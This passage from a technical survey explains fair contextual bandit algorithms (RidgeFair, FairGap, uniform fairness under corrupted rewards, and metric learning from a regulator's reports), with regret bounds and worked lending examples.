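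A fourth loan would remove the lottery. A, B, C and D would all be certain of a loan, and the lender would not have to know how B, C and D compare. More uncertainty about E could add E to the lottery. If E's interval were [0.20, 0.56], it would overlap D's, and B, C, D and E would share two loans, each with a chance of one half.

If the lender may choose any number of people, it no longer needs a lottery. The rule then forbids only accepting someone while rejecting a better applicant in the same round. RidgeFair accepts everyone chained to a person whose interval reaches above zero. Suppose the lender breaks even when 60 per cent of borrowers repay, and measures reward as the repayment probability minus 0.6. The intervals for B, C and D become [0.02, 0.14], [−0.05, 0.05] and [−0.10, −0.02]. The lender can be confident that a loan to D will lose money on average, but it has to make that loan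 if it lends to B. Rejecting C might be unfair to C, who may be better than B, and accepting C without D might be unfair to D. In return, the algorithm accepts every applicant whose true expected reward is positive, except in runs where an interval is wrong.

Joseph and colleagues note that a designer can weaken the rule to cover only comparisons between members of different groups, or to protect only the members of one group against less qualified outsiders. RidgeFair satisfies the rule for every pair, so it also satisfies all these weaker versions without data on group membership.

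### From chains to a regret bound

When there is one place to fill and the intervals are correct, the chosen person and the best applicant are in the same chain, so the loss is at most the sum of the interval widths in that chain. This sum is hard to control directly, because the lender sees the outcome only for the person it chose, and the other intervals may stay wide. But the lottery gives everyone in the chain an equal chance, so in a chain of $s$ people, the expected width of the chosen person's interval is the sum divided by $s$. Because $s$ is at most $k$, the sum is at most $k$ times this expected width. The lender narrows the chosen person's interval when it sees the outcome, and over $T$ rounds the widths of the chosen intervals add up to at most order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. The regret is therefore at most order $dk\sqrt{T}$.

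UCB has a bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$, so chaining multiplies the bound by $k$, as it did in the classic problem.

With $m$ places, RidgeFair takes the same number of people from each chain as a lender with perfect knowledge would. Each person it chose can be paired with one of the truly best $m$ from the same chain, and each pair loses no more than in the case of one place. When the lender may choose any number, up to $k$ people can each cause such a loss. The three bounds have a common form,

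$$dkj\sqrt{T},$$

where $j$ is 1, $m$ or $k$.

The 2016 model gave each population its own weights. RidgeFair can reproduce this with a longer feature list that has one block per population and zeros outside the applicant's own block. The list then has $dk$ entries, and the bound for one place becomes $dk^2\sqrt{T}$. This bound starts to guarantee something after about $d^2k^4$ rounds, compared with $d^3k^6$ for the 2016 bound. For three populations and ten features, that is 8,100 rounds instead of 729,000. If a single set of weights fits everyone, the figure drops to $d^2k^2$, or 900. Constants and logarithms raise all three numbers, as the wide intervals in the example above suggest.

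In the classic problem, each of $k$ classes has its own feature, so $d = k$ and the general RidgeFair bound is $k^2\sqrt{T}$. FairBandits achieves $k^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, and no fair algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. For a hundred classes, the RidgeFair bound is therefore ten times larger than necessary.

### Very large choice sets

The RidgeFair bound grows with the number of applicants per round and becomes useless when that number is unlimited. To study this case, Joseph and colleagues let the learner choose from an infinite set, which idealizes a very large pool of applicants. One example is a square that contains every combination of two features between −1 and 1.

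A linear reward is always highest at a corner of the choice set. If the true weights are (1, 0.1), the corner (1, 1) has an expected reward of 1.1 and the next best corner, (1, −1), has 0.9. The difference of 0.2 is the *gap*. If the choice set changes over time, the gap is the smallest such difference across all rounds.

FairGap, the algorithm for this setting, starts by drawing points uniformly from the whole set. Once it has enough data to estimate the weights, it puts intervals around the estimated rewards of the two corners where those estimates are highest. If the intervals do not overlap, it chooses the better corner with certainty. Otherwise it draws another point uniformly, as before.

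A lottery between only the two leading corners would be unfair. In the example, it would give (1, −1) a chance of one half and the neighbouring point (1, −0.99) no chance, although the neighbour's expected reward is higher, at 0.901 against 0.9. Every point in the square has neighbours that are almost as good or slightly better, so the learner cannot single out any point until it knows which corner is best. The learner may still mix fair lotteries. In the short companion paper, Joseph and colleagues give the example of choosing the uniquely best point half the time and a uniformly random point the other half.

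For a given family of choice sets, FairGap's regret is of order

$$\frac{\ln T}{\text{gap}^2}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of options, so FairGap can also be useful for a large finite pool if the best applicant is clearly ahead in every round. A near-tie for first place in even one round makes the gap small and weakens the guarantee for the whole run.

Drawing a perfectly uniform point from a complicated set with many dimensions is computationally hard, so an efficient version of FairGap draws almost uniform points. It satisfies a slightly weaker rule, which requires the learner's lottery to always be close to a fair one. Its regret is of the same order as the original's.

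### Why the gap matters

Without the fairness rule, a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on the square, whatever the weights. Joseph and colleagues proved that a fair learner cannot have such a bound, because on some problems with a given gap its regret is at least of order 1/gap, up to logarithmic factors.

In this construction, the learner knows that the first weight is 1 and that the second is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. The noise in each reward is uniform between −1 and 1. An observation rules out some values of the second weight only if the noise falls near one end of its range, which happens with probability at most 2ε. With ε at 0.01, the learner waits at least 50 rounds on average before it learns anything about the second weight.

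During that time the learner must choose uniformly from the whole square. Two points with the same first feature differ only in the second, and the learner does not know whether the second weight is positive or negative, so their chances must be equal. The same is true of the bottom right corner, (1, −1), and the point (0.99, 1) on the top edge. The second point is better if the second weight is above 0.005, which has a probability of one quarter, and that is too much doubt for the learner to favour either point. A chain of points with equal chances can therefore go from the bottom edge to the top while moving 0.01 to the left, drop straight down, and repeat. After 200 such steps it reaches the left edge. The learner knows from the start that expected rewards are near −1 on the left edge and about 1 on the right edge.

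Choosing uniformly loses about 1 per round, or about 50 before the first informative observation. A learner not bound by the fairness rule could pick (1, 0) immediately and lose at most 0.01 per round. Since ε can be as small as $1/T$, a fair learner can end up choosing uniformly for a constant fraction of any planned run.

The kind of noise probably explains part of the difference between the lower bound of 1/gap and FairGap's 1/gap². Uniform noise has sharp edges, so one lucky observation can be enough to determine the sign of a weight. With bell-shaped noise, this takes about 1/ε² observations for a weight of size ε.

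The result requires at least two features. With one feature between −1 and 1, the best choice is −1 or 1, depending on the sign of the weight $\beta$. A learner can draw points at random until it has determined the sign, which takes about $1/\beta^2$ rounds and loses about $|\beta|$ in each. The total loss over $T$ rounds is therefore at most about the smaller of $1/|\beta|$ and $|\beta|T$, which is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ for every weight.

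### A circle that no fair algorithm learns

A circle has no corners, so the gap is zero for every set of weights. Joseph and colleagues proved that a fair algorithm choosing from the unit circle has regret proportional to $T$.

Suppose the weights also form a point on the circle. That point is the best choice, and other points get worse the further they lie from it. After many observations, the learner might know that the weights lie between 29 and 31 degrees. It cannot confidently rank two points if the direction halfway between them falls well inside this range. The point at 100 degrees is therefore tied with the points from −41 to −39 degrees on the other side. The point at −41 is also tied with those from 100 to 102, and the point at −39 with those from 98 to 100. So two links can move the chain by up to 2 degrees in either direction, and enough links take it all the way round the circle.

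More data would narrow the range to a tenth or a thousandth of a degree, but a chain with more links would still connect the points. The learner therefore has to choose uniformly in every round, and it earns 0 on average, while the best point earns 1. An ordinary learner that chose a point one degree away from the best direction would lose about 0.00015 per round.

A real pool of applicants is finite, so it never fills the whole circle. With 360 applicants spaced one degree apart, the long chain breaks once the learner knows the direction to within half a degree, because the points halfway between pairs of applicants are half a degree apart. The impossibility result describes the limit as the spacing between applicants shrinks to zero, where the period of equal treatment never ends.

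### Fairness to every viewer who might arrive

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness* concerns the platform described earlier, with a fixed set of $K$ video creators and a stream of random viewers. Zhang and Wang call an algorithm uniformly fair if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round and for every possible viewer profile $x$, it would give any creator $i$ a higher chance of being chosen than another creator $j$ only if $f_i(x) > f_j(x)$.

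The rule therefore also constrains what the platform would have done with viewers who never came. It protects the creators, not the viewers.

Their linear algorithm keeps separate weights for each creator and begins with a number of random rounds proportional to $\ln T$. It uses the data from those rounds to set aside creators who are clearly worse for the current viewer, by a fixed margin. Among the remaining creators, it uses all the data so far to link those whose estimates differ by less than a threshold of order $\sqrt{\ln T/t}$, then draws from the top chain with equal probabilities. The algorithm is uniformly fair with probability at least $1 - 1/T$.

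Its regret of order $\ln^2 T$ is the *minimax* rate with the fairness rule, meaning the best that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem of the kind considered. Without the rule, the minimax rate is the ordinary $\ln T$. Over 10,000 rounds, $\ln T$ is about 9 and $\ln^2 T$ is about 85. Over a million rounds, $\ln T$ is about 14 and $\ln^2 T$ is about 191.

The proof that $\ln^2 T$ is unavoidable uses a problem with two creators. Each viewer is a number $x$, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Creator 1's expected reward is $x$, while creator 2's is $\theta$ for every viewer. The platform knows only that $\theta$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Creator 1 is better for viewers with $x$ above $\theta$, and creator 2 is better for those with $x$ below it.

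A reward-maximizing platform estimates $\theta$ and switches creators at its estimate. If the estimate is 0.20 and the true value is 0.23, the platform is unfair to creator 2 with every viewer between those values, though it loses at most 0.03 in reward on each. A uniformly fair platform has to keep giving the creators equal chances for all viewers near its estimate, a range Zhang and Wang call a "confusion zone". After 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03, but $\sqrt{\ln T/t}$, which sets the scale of the zone, is about 0.10.

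The proof that the platform cannot make the zone much smaller redraws the true $\theta$ from its posterior distribution, as in the lower bound for FairBandits. Within the zone, each creator has a posterior probability of at least $\sqrt{\delta}$ of being the better one. If $\delta$ is 1/10,000, this is 1 per cent. A platform that favoured either creator there would be wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, a hundred times more often than $\delta$ allows. The platform can favour someone on a small part of the zone without exceeding $\delta$, but that part's share of the zone shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

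### Reconciling a mild cost with the harsh ones

An extra factor of $\ln T$ looks negligible beside a cubic or exponential delay. The results are compatible because they depend on different assumptions. The table gives orders of magnitude and leaves out most logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Who or what arrives | Near-ties | Regret without the rule | Regret with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classes | The same $k$ classes every round | May last for ever | $\sqrt{kT}$ | $k^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
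| Linear rewards, RidgeFair | Any applicants, in the worst order | May recur every round | $d\sqrt{T}$ | At most $dk\sqrt{T}$ |
| Conjunctions | Any applicants, in the worst order | May recur every round | $k^2d$ | At least $2^d$ |
| Unit circle | The same infinite set every round | Everywhere | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T$ |
| Fixed creators, linear rewards | Random viewers | Rare | $\ln T$ | $\ln^2 T$ |

Random arrivals account for much of the difference. If the confusion zone has width $w$, the expected loss on a random viewer is only about $w^2$, because few viewers fall into the zone. An adversary could send every viewer into the zone, raising the loss per viewer to about $w$. In the 2016 model of Joseph and colleagues, an adversary chooses the contexts. With $w = \sqrt{\ln T/t}$ and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the sum of $w^2$ is about 85, compared with about 600 for the sum of $w$.

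Random viewers also reduce an ordinary learner's regret. Its uncertain zone has a width of about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and its total regret is about 9 with random viewers and 200 with adversarial ones. In this two-creator problem, fairness therefore multiplies regret by about 9 when viewers are random and by only 3 when they are adversarial, although total regret is still lower with random viewers.

Zhang and Wang assume that near-ties are rare. Under this *margin condition*, the probability of drawing a viewer for whom two creators differ by less than some small amount is at most proportional to that amount. They also assume that each creator is clearly best for some share of viewers. This second assumption also fails in the classic problem.

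The $\ln^2 T$ rate also leaves out factors that depend on the number of creators. Multiplying out these factors in their proof gives a regret bound that grows at least as fast as $K^6$. This bound may overstate the actual regret, but the $\ln^2 T$ rate alone gives little information about regret on a platform with thousands of creators. Their model also requires the same creators to return every round so that the platform can learn about each one. A lender that sees each applicant only once could use the model by treating populations as arms, but could not use it to compare several applicants from the same population.

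### Rewards that are smooth but not linear

A viewer's interest in a creator may rise and fall with age or time of day in ways that a weighted sum cannot capture, so Zhang and Wang also consider reward functions that are assumed only to be smooth. Their algorithm divides the space of viewer profiles into small cells, estimates rewards in each cell from nearby viewers, and keeps a list of active creators for each cell. It works in stages of increasing length. After each stage, it removes from each cell's list the creators who are no longer chained to the one with the best estimate in that cell.

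Write $s$ for the smoothness of the functions, roughly the number of times one can differentiate them, and $a$ for the rarity of near-ties, where $a = 1$ is the margin condition above and smaller values allow more near-ties. Up to logarithms, the regret is

$$T^{\frac{s+d-as}{2s+d}}.$$

With $s = 2$ and $a = 1$, this is $T^{1/3}$ for two features and about $T^{0.71}$ for ten. When $as \le d$, which holds in both examples, no algorithm can do better even without the fairness rule, so the rule worsens the rate by at most logarithmic factors. When $as > d$, the best possible rate is still unknown.

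A learner gathers data about a creator only from the viewers it shows that creator to. If it stops showing a creator to most viewers in some region, it may be unable to estimate that creator's reward for the few who remain. An ordinary algorithm can drop the creator there, but with three or more creators this may be unfair. To rule out such small groups of remaining viewers, Zhang and Wang also assume that a creator's shortfall grows quickly enough with distance from the region where that creator is best. They exempt creators whose shortfall is tiny everywhere.

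### Corrupted rewards

A fair learner can favour one arm over another only on the evidence of past rewards. On a platform, the people who benefit may be able to influence that evidence, for example through false ratings. Zhang and Wang model this with an attacker who can change the observed rewards by a total of at most $C$ over the whole run. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the true reward functions and sees each viewer and choice before acting.

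They call an algorithm persistently unfair if, after an initial period, there is at least a fixed probability in every round that some arm is clearly less likely to be chosen than another arm that is no better. A corruption budget that grows only like a power of $\ln T$ is enough to make their smooth algorithm persistently unfair, so the number of unfair rounds is proportional to $T$. In problems where two arms are equally good for a sizeable share of viewers, this can happen while the regret bound keeps the same order, because choosing either of two equally good arms loses no reward. An operator that monitored only total reward could therefore miss that one creator was losing most of the audience to another of equal merit.

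A budget of the same order can also make both the linear and the smooth algorithm persistently unfair and give them regret proportional to $T$. For the smooth algorithm, this requires that some arm is clearly ahead for some viewers.

Zhang and Wang's results suggest that this weakness extends beyond merit-based fairness, although they present it as one that such fairness creates. With two arms, the same theorems apply to an earlier algorithm for smooth rewards whose designers were concerned only with reward. These methods all stop experimenting once the data look conclusive.

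Their remedy is to demand more evidence. The robust linear algorithm lengthens the initial random period by an amount proportional to $C$ and adds a term proportional to $C/t$ to the threshold for linking two arms. It remains uniformly fair with a failure probability of at most $1/T$, and its regret is of order

$$\ln^2 T + C.$$

No algorithm that stays uniformly fair under corruption can improve on this order. For smooth rewards, corruption adds a term of order $C$ when $as \ge d$. Otherwise, the added term is a product of powers of $C$ and $T$, such as $C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when $s = 2$, $a = 1$ and there are ten features.

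The learner must know $C$, or an upper bound on it, in advance, and Zhang and Wang leave the case of an unknown budget open. The guarantee also helps little against a steady bias. If supervisors mark one population down by 0.1 every time, the total corruption can reach $0.1T$, and the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$. Given the size of the bias, the algorithm would still be fair by the true rewards, but only because it would keep treating applicants as unresolved whenever the bias could explain the difference between them.

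### Simulations and a wine broker

Zhang and Wang tested the linear algorithm on a simulated problem with ten arms and ten features, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Every arm had its own weights, so different arms were best for different contexts, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. They ran each algorithm ten times for 5,000 rounds without corruption and ten times for 10,000 rounds with a corruption budget of 200.

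Another test uses real data on 6,497 wines, with eleven chemical measurements and a quality score for each. A broker sees only the measurements before assigning each wine to an economy, mid-range or premium agent. The agents' profits are invented functions of the score, set so that the economy agent does best with poor wines and the premium agent with good ones. Each algorithm goes through the wines in ten random orders.

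The table shows the average regret, followed by the average number of unfair rounds. The forced-sampling algorithm reserves certain rounds for trying each arm, and the greedy one always picks the arm with the highest estimate.

| Algorithm | Simulation | Simulation, corrupted | Wine | Wine, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 425; 12 | 7,069; 4,752 | 1,077; 168 | 2,737; 3,409 |
| Robust fair | not tested | 2,771; 446 | not tested | 1,775; 251 |
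| UCB | 319; 352 | 3,525; 3,902 | 667; 693 | 2,770; 3,640 |
| Greedy | 625; 785 | 5,192; 5,054 | 944; 1,029 | 2,782; 3,660 |
| Forced sampling | 853; 1,083 | 6,674; 5,575 | 915; 956 | 2,779; 3,654 |
| Equal lottery | 11,413; 0 | 22,860; 0 | 2,147; 0 | 2,147; 0 |

Without corruption, the fair algorithm had about a third more regret than UCB in the simulation and about 60 per cent more in the wine test, but far fewer unfair rounds. In the corrupted simulation, the fair algorithm lost more reward than any other learning algorithm. In the corrupted wine test, all the learning algorithms except the robust one did worse than an equal lottery.

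The smooth versions were tested in a separate simulation, with four arms and two features, and on the wine data, where a neural network compressed the measurements into three numbers. Without corruption, the fair algorithm had less regret and fewer unfair rounds than an ordinary smooth algorithm in both tests. In the simulation, its regret was 345 against 413, and it was unfair in 0.1 rounds per run against 939. On the wines, its regret was 764 against 1,001, and it was unfair in 135 rounds against 912. Under corruption, the fair algorithm had more regret than the ordinary one, with 1,933 against 1,635 in the simulation and 2,606 against 1,979 on the wines. The robust version reduced regret to 1,383 in the simulation and 1,620 on the wines, with 148 and 239 unfair rounds respectively.

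These tests check fairness only for the contexts that arrived, so in that respect they are less demanding than the theorems. The simulation also used an initial lottery of about 170 rounds, while the proof of fairness requires more than a million for a problem with ten arms and ten features. Zhang and Wang describe their constants as calibrated for runs of this length. The shorter lottery makes the algorithm practical, but it may also be why the fair algorithm still had 12 unfair rounds on average.

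The wine test does not satisfy the assumptions of the linear theorem either. The mid-range agent is never better than both other agents, because its profit never exceeds 1 and the economy and premium agents' profits always add up to 2. The count of unfair rounds also leaves out pairs of agents whose profits differ by less than 0.01, which includes every pair when a wine has a score of 6, because all three agents then earn the same. The test therefore cannot detect favouritism between equals, which corruption can cause without raising regret.

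## Learning an unknown similarity metric from reported violations

The 2016 rule defines similarity by expected reward, so a lender that knows who is best loses no reward by following it. Gillen and colleagues studied a lender that must meet someone else's standard of similarity and learn that standard from complaints.

### When similarity is not merit

Gillen and colleagues give two reasons why similarity might differ from merit. A college may want to make up for past discrimination by treating disadvantaged applicants much like others, even if it expects them to get lower grades. Dwork and colleagues had already noted that some admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. A regulator may also want comparisons to depend only on traits people can change, which excludes race, age and gender even where they predict the outcome.

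Suppose a lender sees each applicant's repayment record and age, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The expected reward is 0.9 times the record plus 0.2 times the age. Applicant A has a record of 0.8 and an age of 0.4, which gives an expected reward of 0.8. Applicant B has a record of 0.6 and an age of −0.2, which gives 0.5. The regulator ignores age and measures the distance between two people by the difference in their records, which is 0.2 for A and B. Under the 2016 rule, the lender may choose A every time. Under Lipschitz fairness with the regulator's metric, A's chance of being chosen may exceed B's by at most 0.2.

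A metric can limit the gap between two people's chances, but it cannot require the lender to favour B, because equal chances satisfy every metric. A college that wanted to give disadvantaged applicants better odds than others would need a different kind of rule.

### The best fair lottery

If the lender knows the expected rewards $r_i$ and the distances, it can find the best fair selection probabilities for a round by solving a *linear program*, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Gillen and colleagues use this one:

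$$\text{maximize } \sum_i \pi_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\pi_i - \pi_j| \le d(x_i, x_j) \text{ for all } i, j, \quad \sum_i \pi_i \le 1, \quad \pi_i \ge 0.$$

The chances may add up to less than 1, so the lender may sometimes make no loan. Dwork and colleagues had proposed a similar program for a whole population with a known metric. Here the lender solves a small program each round for the $k$ applicants.

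With A and B, the lender wants the gap as wide as the constraint allows. The chances must add up to 1 and differ by 0.2, so they are 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Always choosing A would earn 0.8, so the fairness constraint lowers the expected reward by 0.12 in every such round, however much the lender knows. Xue and colleagues find the same kind of permanent loss for a lender that approves or rejects one applicant at a time.

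Gillen and colleagues measure regret against the best fair policy, which plays this lottery in every round:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \sum_i \pi_i^{*t} r_i^t - \sum_i \pi_i^t r_i^t \Big],$$

where $\pi^{*t}$ solves the program with the true rewards and distances. If A and B applied in each of 10,000 rounds, a lender that always played 0.6 and 0.4 would have zero regret, although it would have given up 1,200 expected repayments. This regret measures what the lender loses through ignorance. Anyone deciding whether to adopt the regulator's standard would also need to know the 1,200.

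The table shows what happens when the lender solves the program with a wrong distance. The true distance is 0.2.

| Assumed distance | Chances for A and B | Expected reward | Regret | Excess over the permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0.8 |

A lender that believes the distance is 0.4 earns 0.71 and violates the constraint by 0.2. Its regret is negative because it earns more than any fair lender could. Low regret is therefore a useful guarantee only if violations are also rare, and Gillen and colleagues aim to limit both regret and violations.

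### What the regulator reports

In each round, an adversary picks the applicants, and the lender sets their selection probabilities, draws one person, and sees that person's reward. A *fairness oracle* then lists every pair whose selection probabilities differed by more than the distance between the two people, but not the size of the violation. The oracle represents a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it". For example, the regulator reports A and B if the lender gives them selection probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but reports nothing if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

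The regulator has to see the probabilities, because one loan to A does not show whether A's chance was 60 or 70 per cent. The constraint compares only people in the same round, partly so that choices the lender made before it knew the metric do not restrict its later choices.

### Mahalanobis distance

If the metric could be anything at all, a report about A and B would tell the lender nothing about tomorrow's applicants. Gillen and colleagues therefore assume a *Mahalanobis distance*,

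$$d(x, y) = \lVert Mx - My \rVert,$$

where the matrix $M$ stretches, shrinks or mixes the features before one measures the ordinary straight-line distance. The regulator's matrix in the example keeps the record as it is and multiplies age by zero. Two people who differ only in age are then at distance 0 and must have equal chances.

The lender does not know $M$. Write $v = x - y$ for the difference between two people's features and $G = M^\top M$. Squaring the distance gives

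$$d(x, y)^2 = v^\top G v = \sum_{a,b} G_{ab}\, v_a v_b.$$

For A and B, $v$ is (0.2, 0.6), so the squared distance is

$$0.04\,G_{11} + 0.24\,G_{12} + 0.36\,G_{22}.$$

The lender can compute the three coefficients from the applications, so only the entries of $G$ are unknown. The squared distance is linear in these unknowns, while the square root makes the distance itself nonlinear. In the example, $G_{11}$ is 1 and the other entries are 0, so the squared distance is 0.04 and the distance is 0.2.

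Each report becomes a linear inequality. If the lender assumed a distance of 0.4 and the regulator objected, the expression above must be less than 0.16. The same $G$ applies to every pair, so complaints about past applicants help the lender judge new ones.

### Searching with answers of "too large" or "not too large"

Gillen and colleagues estimate squared distances with an algorithm from *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016). It was designed for problems such as choosing drug doses, where a doctor learns only whether each patient's dose was too low or too high. In general, there are $m$ unknown numbers. In each round the algorithm receives a list of coefficients, guesses the weighted sum of the unknowns, and is told only whether the guess was above the true value. Even so, at most about $m \log(m/\varepsilon)$ of its guesses are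 off by more than $\varepsilon$, however long it runs and however the coefficients are chosen.

The algorithm tracks every value of the unknowns that fits the answers so far. These values form a convex region, and each guess cuts it in two. If the cut passes through the region's centre of mass, each part has at least $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) of the volume, so every answer removes at least that fraction.

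A region with little volume can still be long and thin, which leaves much uncertainty along the long direction. Cutting the region lengthwise reduces its volume but not this uncertainty. Lobel and colleagues therefore keep a list of directions in which the region is already narrow, widen the region into a box along those directions, and cut through the centre of the widened region. They prove that without this step the number of bad guesses can grow with $m^2$ instead of $m$.

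With a single unknown, the method is ordinary binary search. Suppose A and B apply in every round and the lender knows only that their squared distance is between 0 and 1.

| Round | Guess at squared distance | Implied distance | Chances for A and B | Regulator objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.854, 0.146 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750, 0.250 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 0.677, 0.323 | Yes |
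| 4 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.625, 0.375 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.177 | 0.588, 0.412 | No |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.217 | 0.608, 0.392 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.039 | 0.198 | 0.599, 0.401 | No |

After seven rounds the lender knows that the distance is between 0.198 and 0.217. It has violated the constraint five times, but only the violations in the first three rounds exceeded 0.05.

### One estimator for each pair

With $k$ applicants per round, the algorithm of Gillen and colleagues runs a separate copy of this estimator for each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Each copy guesses a squared distance, and the lender puts the square roots into the linear program and draws an applicant from the resulting lottery. It then gives each copy whatever feedback the regulator's list supports:

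- If the regulator reported the pair, the guess was too large. The program kept the gap between the two chances within the guessed distance, so a gap above the true distance means that the guess was above it too.
- If the regulator did not report the pair and the gap equals the guessed distance, the constraint is *tight*. The guess was then not too large.
- If the regulator did not report the pair and the gap is smaller than the guessed distance, the lender learns nothing about the guess. It restores that copy to its state before the round.

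Suppose a third applicant, C, has an expected reward of 0.4. The lender guesses that A is at distance 0.2 from each of the others, and that B and C are 0.3 apart. The program gives A a chance of 0.467 and gives B and C a chance of 0.267 each. The constraints between A and the others are tight, so the lender gets feedback on both of those distances. B and C have equal chances, so the regulator would report no violation between them whether or not 0.3 was a good guess.

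Restoring a copy doesn't invalidate Lobel and colleagues' guarantee, which holds for any sequence of problems, including one with some rounds left out. The copies all search for the same matrix but don't share information.

### Why optimism and halving pull against each other

The two standard ways to choose a guess while the distance is uncertain each work well for only one of the lender's goals. An optimistic lender assumes the largest distance that fits the reports, since looser constraints allow higher rewards. It never earns less than the best fair policy, but it may learn very little from each complaint. If it starts at a distance of 1 and lowers its guess by 0.01 after every complaint, it treats B unfairly 80 times before it reaches 0.2. A *halving* algorithm guesses near the middle of the remaining possibilities, so each complaint rules out a large share of them. But some of its guesses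 will be too low, and the lender then loses reward without anybody complaining.

Gillen and colleagues use central guesses for the distances and prove that a lender that loses much reward through a low guess also gets feedback on it. A wrong guess at a slack constraint does not reduce the reward, because loosening a constraint that isn't binding does not change the best lottery. If every guess at a tight constraint is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the lender loses at most $k^3\varepsilon$ in that round. This is because there are fewer than $k^2$ pairs, and lowering one distance by $\varepsilon$ reduces the best reward by at most $k\varepsilon$, since the lender could satisfy the new constraint by reducing some applicants' chances by at most $\varepsilon$ each and giving that probability to nobody. If some guess at a tight constraint is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the lender may lose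 more in that round, but the copy that made the guess receives feedback, and it can make only a limited number of such bad guesses.

When the lender doesn't know the rewards, it can still be optimistic by putting the upper ends of confidence intervals like RidgeFair's into the linear program. The 2016 rule forbids such optimism, but Lipschitz fairness allows it, because the metric limits the size of the gap between two people's chances but not its direction. The lender could give B a chance of 0.6 and A 0.4 merely because it had lent to fewer people like B, which is the kind of effect of ignorance that the 2016 rule was designed to prevent.

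To see how the two kinds of error combine, let $r$ be the true rewards, $r^+$ the upper ends of the intervals and $w$ half their widths. Let $\pi$ be the lender's lottery and $\pi^*$ the best fair one. If the intervals are correct and no tight guess is off by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$r \cdot \pi^* \;\le\; r^+ \cdot \pi^* \;\le\; r^+ \cdot \pi + k^3\varepsilon \;\le\; r \cdot \pi + 2w \cdot \pi + k^3\varepsilon.$$

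The first step holds because the upper ends are at least the true rewards. The second holds because $\pi$ is the best lottery for $r^+$ under distances that are nearly right wherever they matter. The third holds because an upper end exceeds the true reward by at most the interval's width. The lender therefore loses at most the expected width of the chosen applicant's interval plus $k^3\varepsilon$. As with RidgeFair, these widths add up to order $d\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is now the number of features.

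### Two guarantees that share one setting

A matrix for $d$ features has $d^2$ entries, so each copy makes at most about $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$ bad guesses. There are fewer than $k^2$ copies, so the number of pairs whose chances differ by more than their distance plus $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

$$k^2 d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon).$$

This bound holds with certainty for any sequence of applicants, however long the lender operates. It omits a factor inside the logarithm that accounts for the size of the regulator's matrix. It also doesn't limit violations smaller than $\varepsilon$, which no algorithm can rule out against an adversary.

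The regret combines the rounds with bad guesses, the small errors in all other rounds and the cost of learning the rewards. If the designer sets $\varepsilon$ to $1/(k^3T)$, the small errors add up to at most about 1 over the whole run, and with high probability the regret is at most of order

$$k^2d^2\log T + d\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term comes entirely from learning the rewards, so a lender that already knew them would have only logarithmic regret. The leading term lacks the factor of $k$ in RidgeFair's bound of $dk\sqrt{T}$, since this lender doesn't have to treat everyone in a chain equally while it learns.

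For three applicants per round and ten features, the bound on violations above 0.05 is about 4,800 pairs, ignoring constants. Lowering the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005 raises the bound only to about 8,900. But the designer sets $\varepsilon$, and choosing 0.05 would lose the regret guarantee, because $k^3\varepsilon T$ would exceed $T$. With the much smaller $\varepsilon$ needed for low regret over a million rounds, the bound is about 17,500 pairs. That is a small number for a website that makes a million choices a day, but a lender that makes one loan a day would take 16 years to see that many pairs, so the bound gives its applicants very little protection.

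Gillen and colleagues mention a simpler approach for applicants who arrive at random, in which the lender first learns the metric and then exploits it. The number of violations would then grow as a root of $T$ instead of logarithmically, and regret would be higher.

The algorithm also extends to a lender that may choose any number of applicants. The linear program then limits each applicant's chance of a loan to 1 instead of limiting the sum of the chances. Suppose the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.6, so A is worth 0.2 and B −0.1. Without the fairness constraint, it would lend only to A. The best fair policy lends to A with certainty and to B with probability 0.8, which reduces the expected reward from 0.20 to 0.12. The bound on violations stays the same because its proof doesn't involve rewards, but the regret bound grows by a power of $k$.

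### How much the result assumes

A Mahalanobis distance depends only on the difference between two people's features. A ten-point gap in credit scores must count the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and a twenty-point gap must count exactly twice as much. A regulator's view that small differences are irrelevant but large ones decisive would not fit the model unless the features were transformed first. Gillen and colleagues leave open what happens if the distance is only approximately of this form.

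The regulator must also report every violation and never make a mistake. With 100 applicants, there are 4,950 pairs to check in each round. Missing a violation is worse than losing a piece of data, because the algorithm treats the absence of a report about a tight constraint as evidence. If the regulator had missed the violation in round 4 of the binary search above, the lender would have concluded that the distance was at least 0.25 and permanently ruled out the true value of 0.2. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, drop the assumption about the form of the metric and require the regulator to report only one unfair pair per round.

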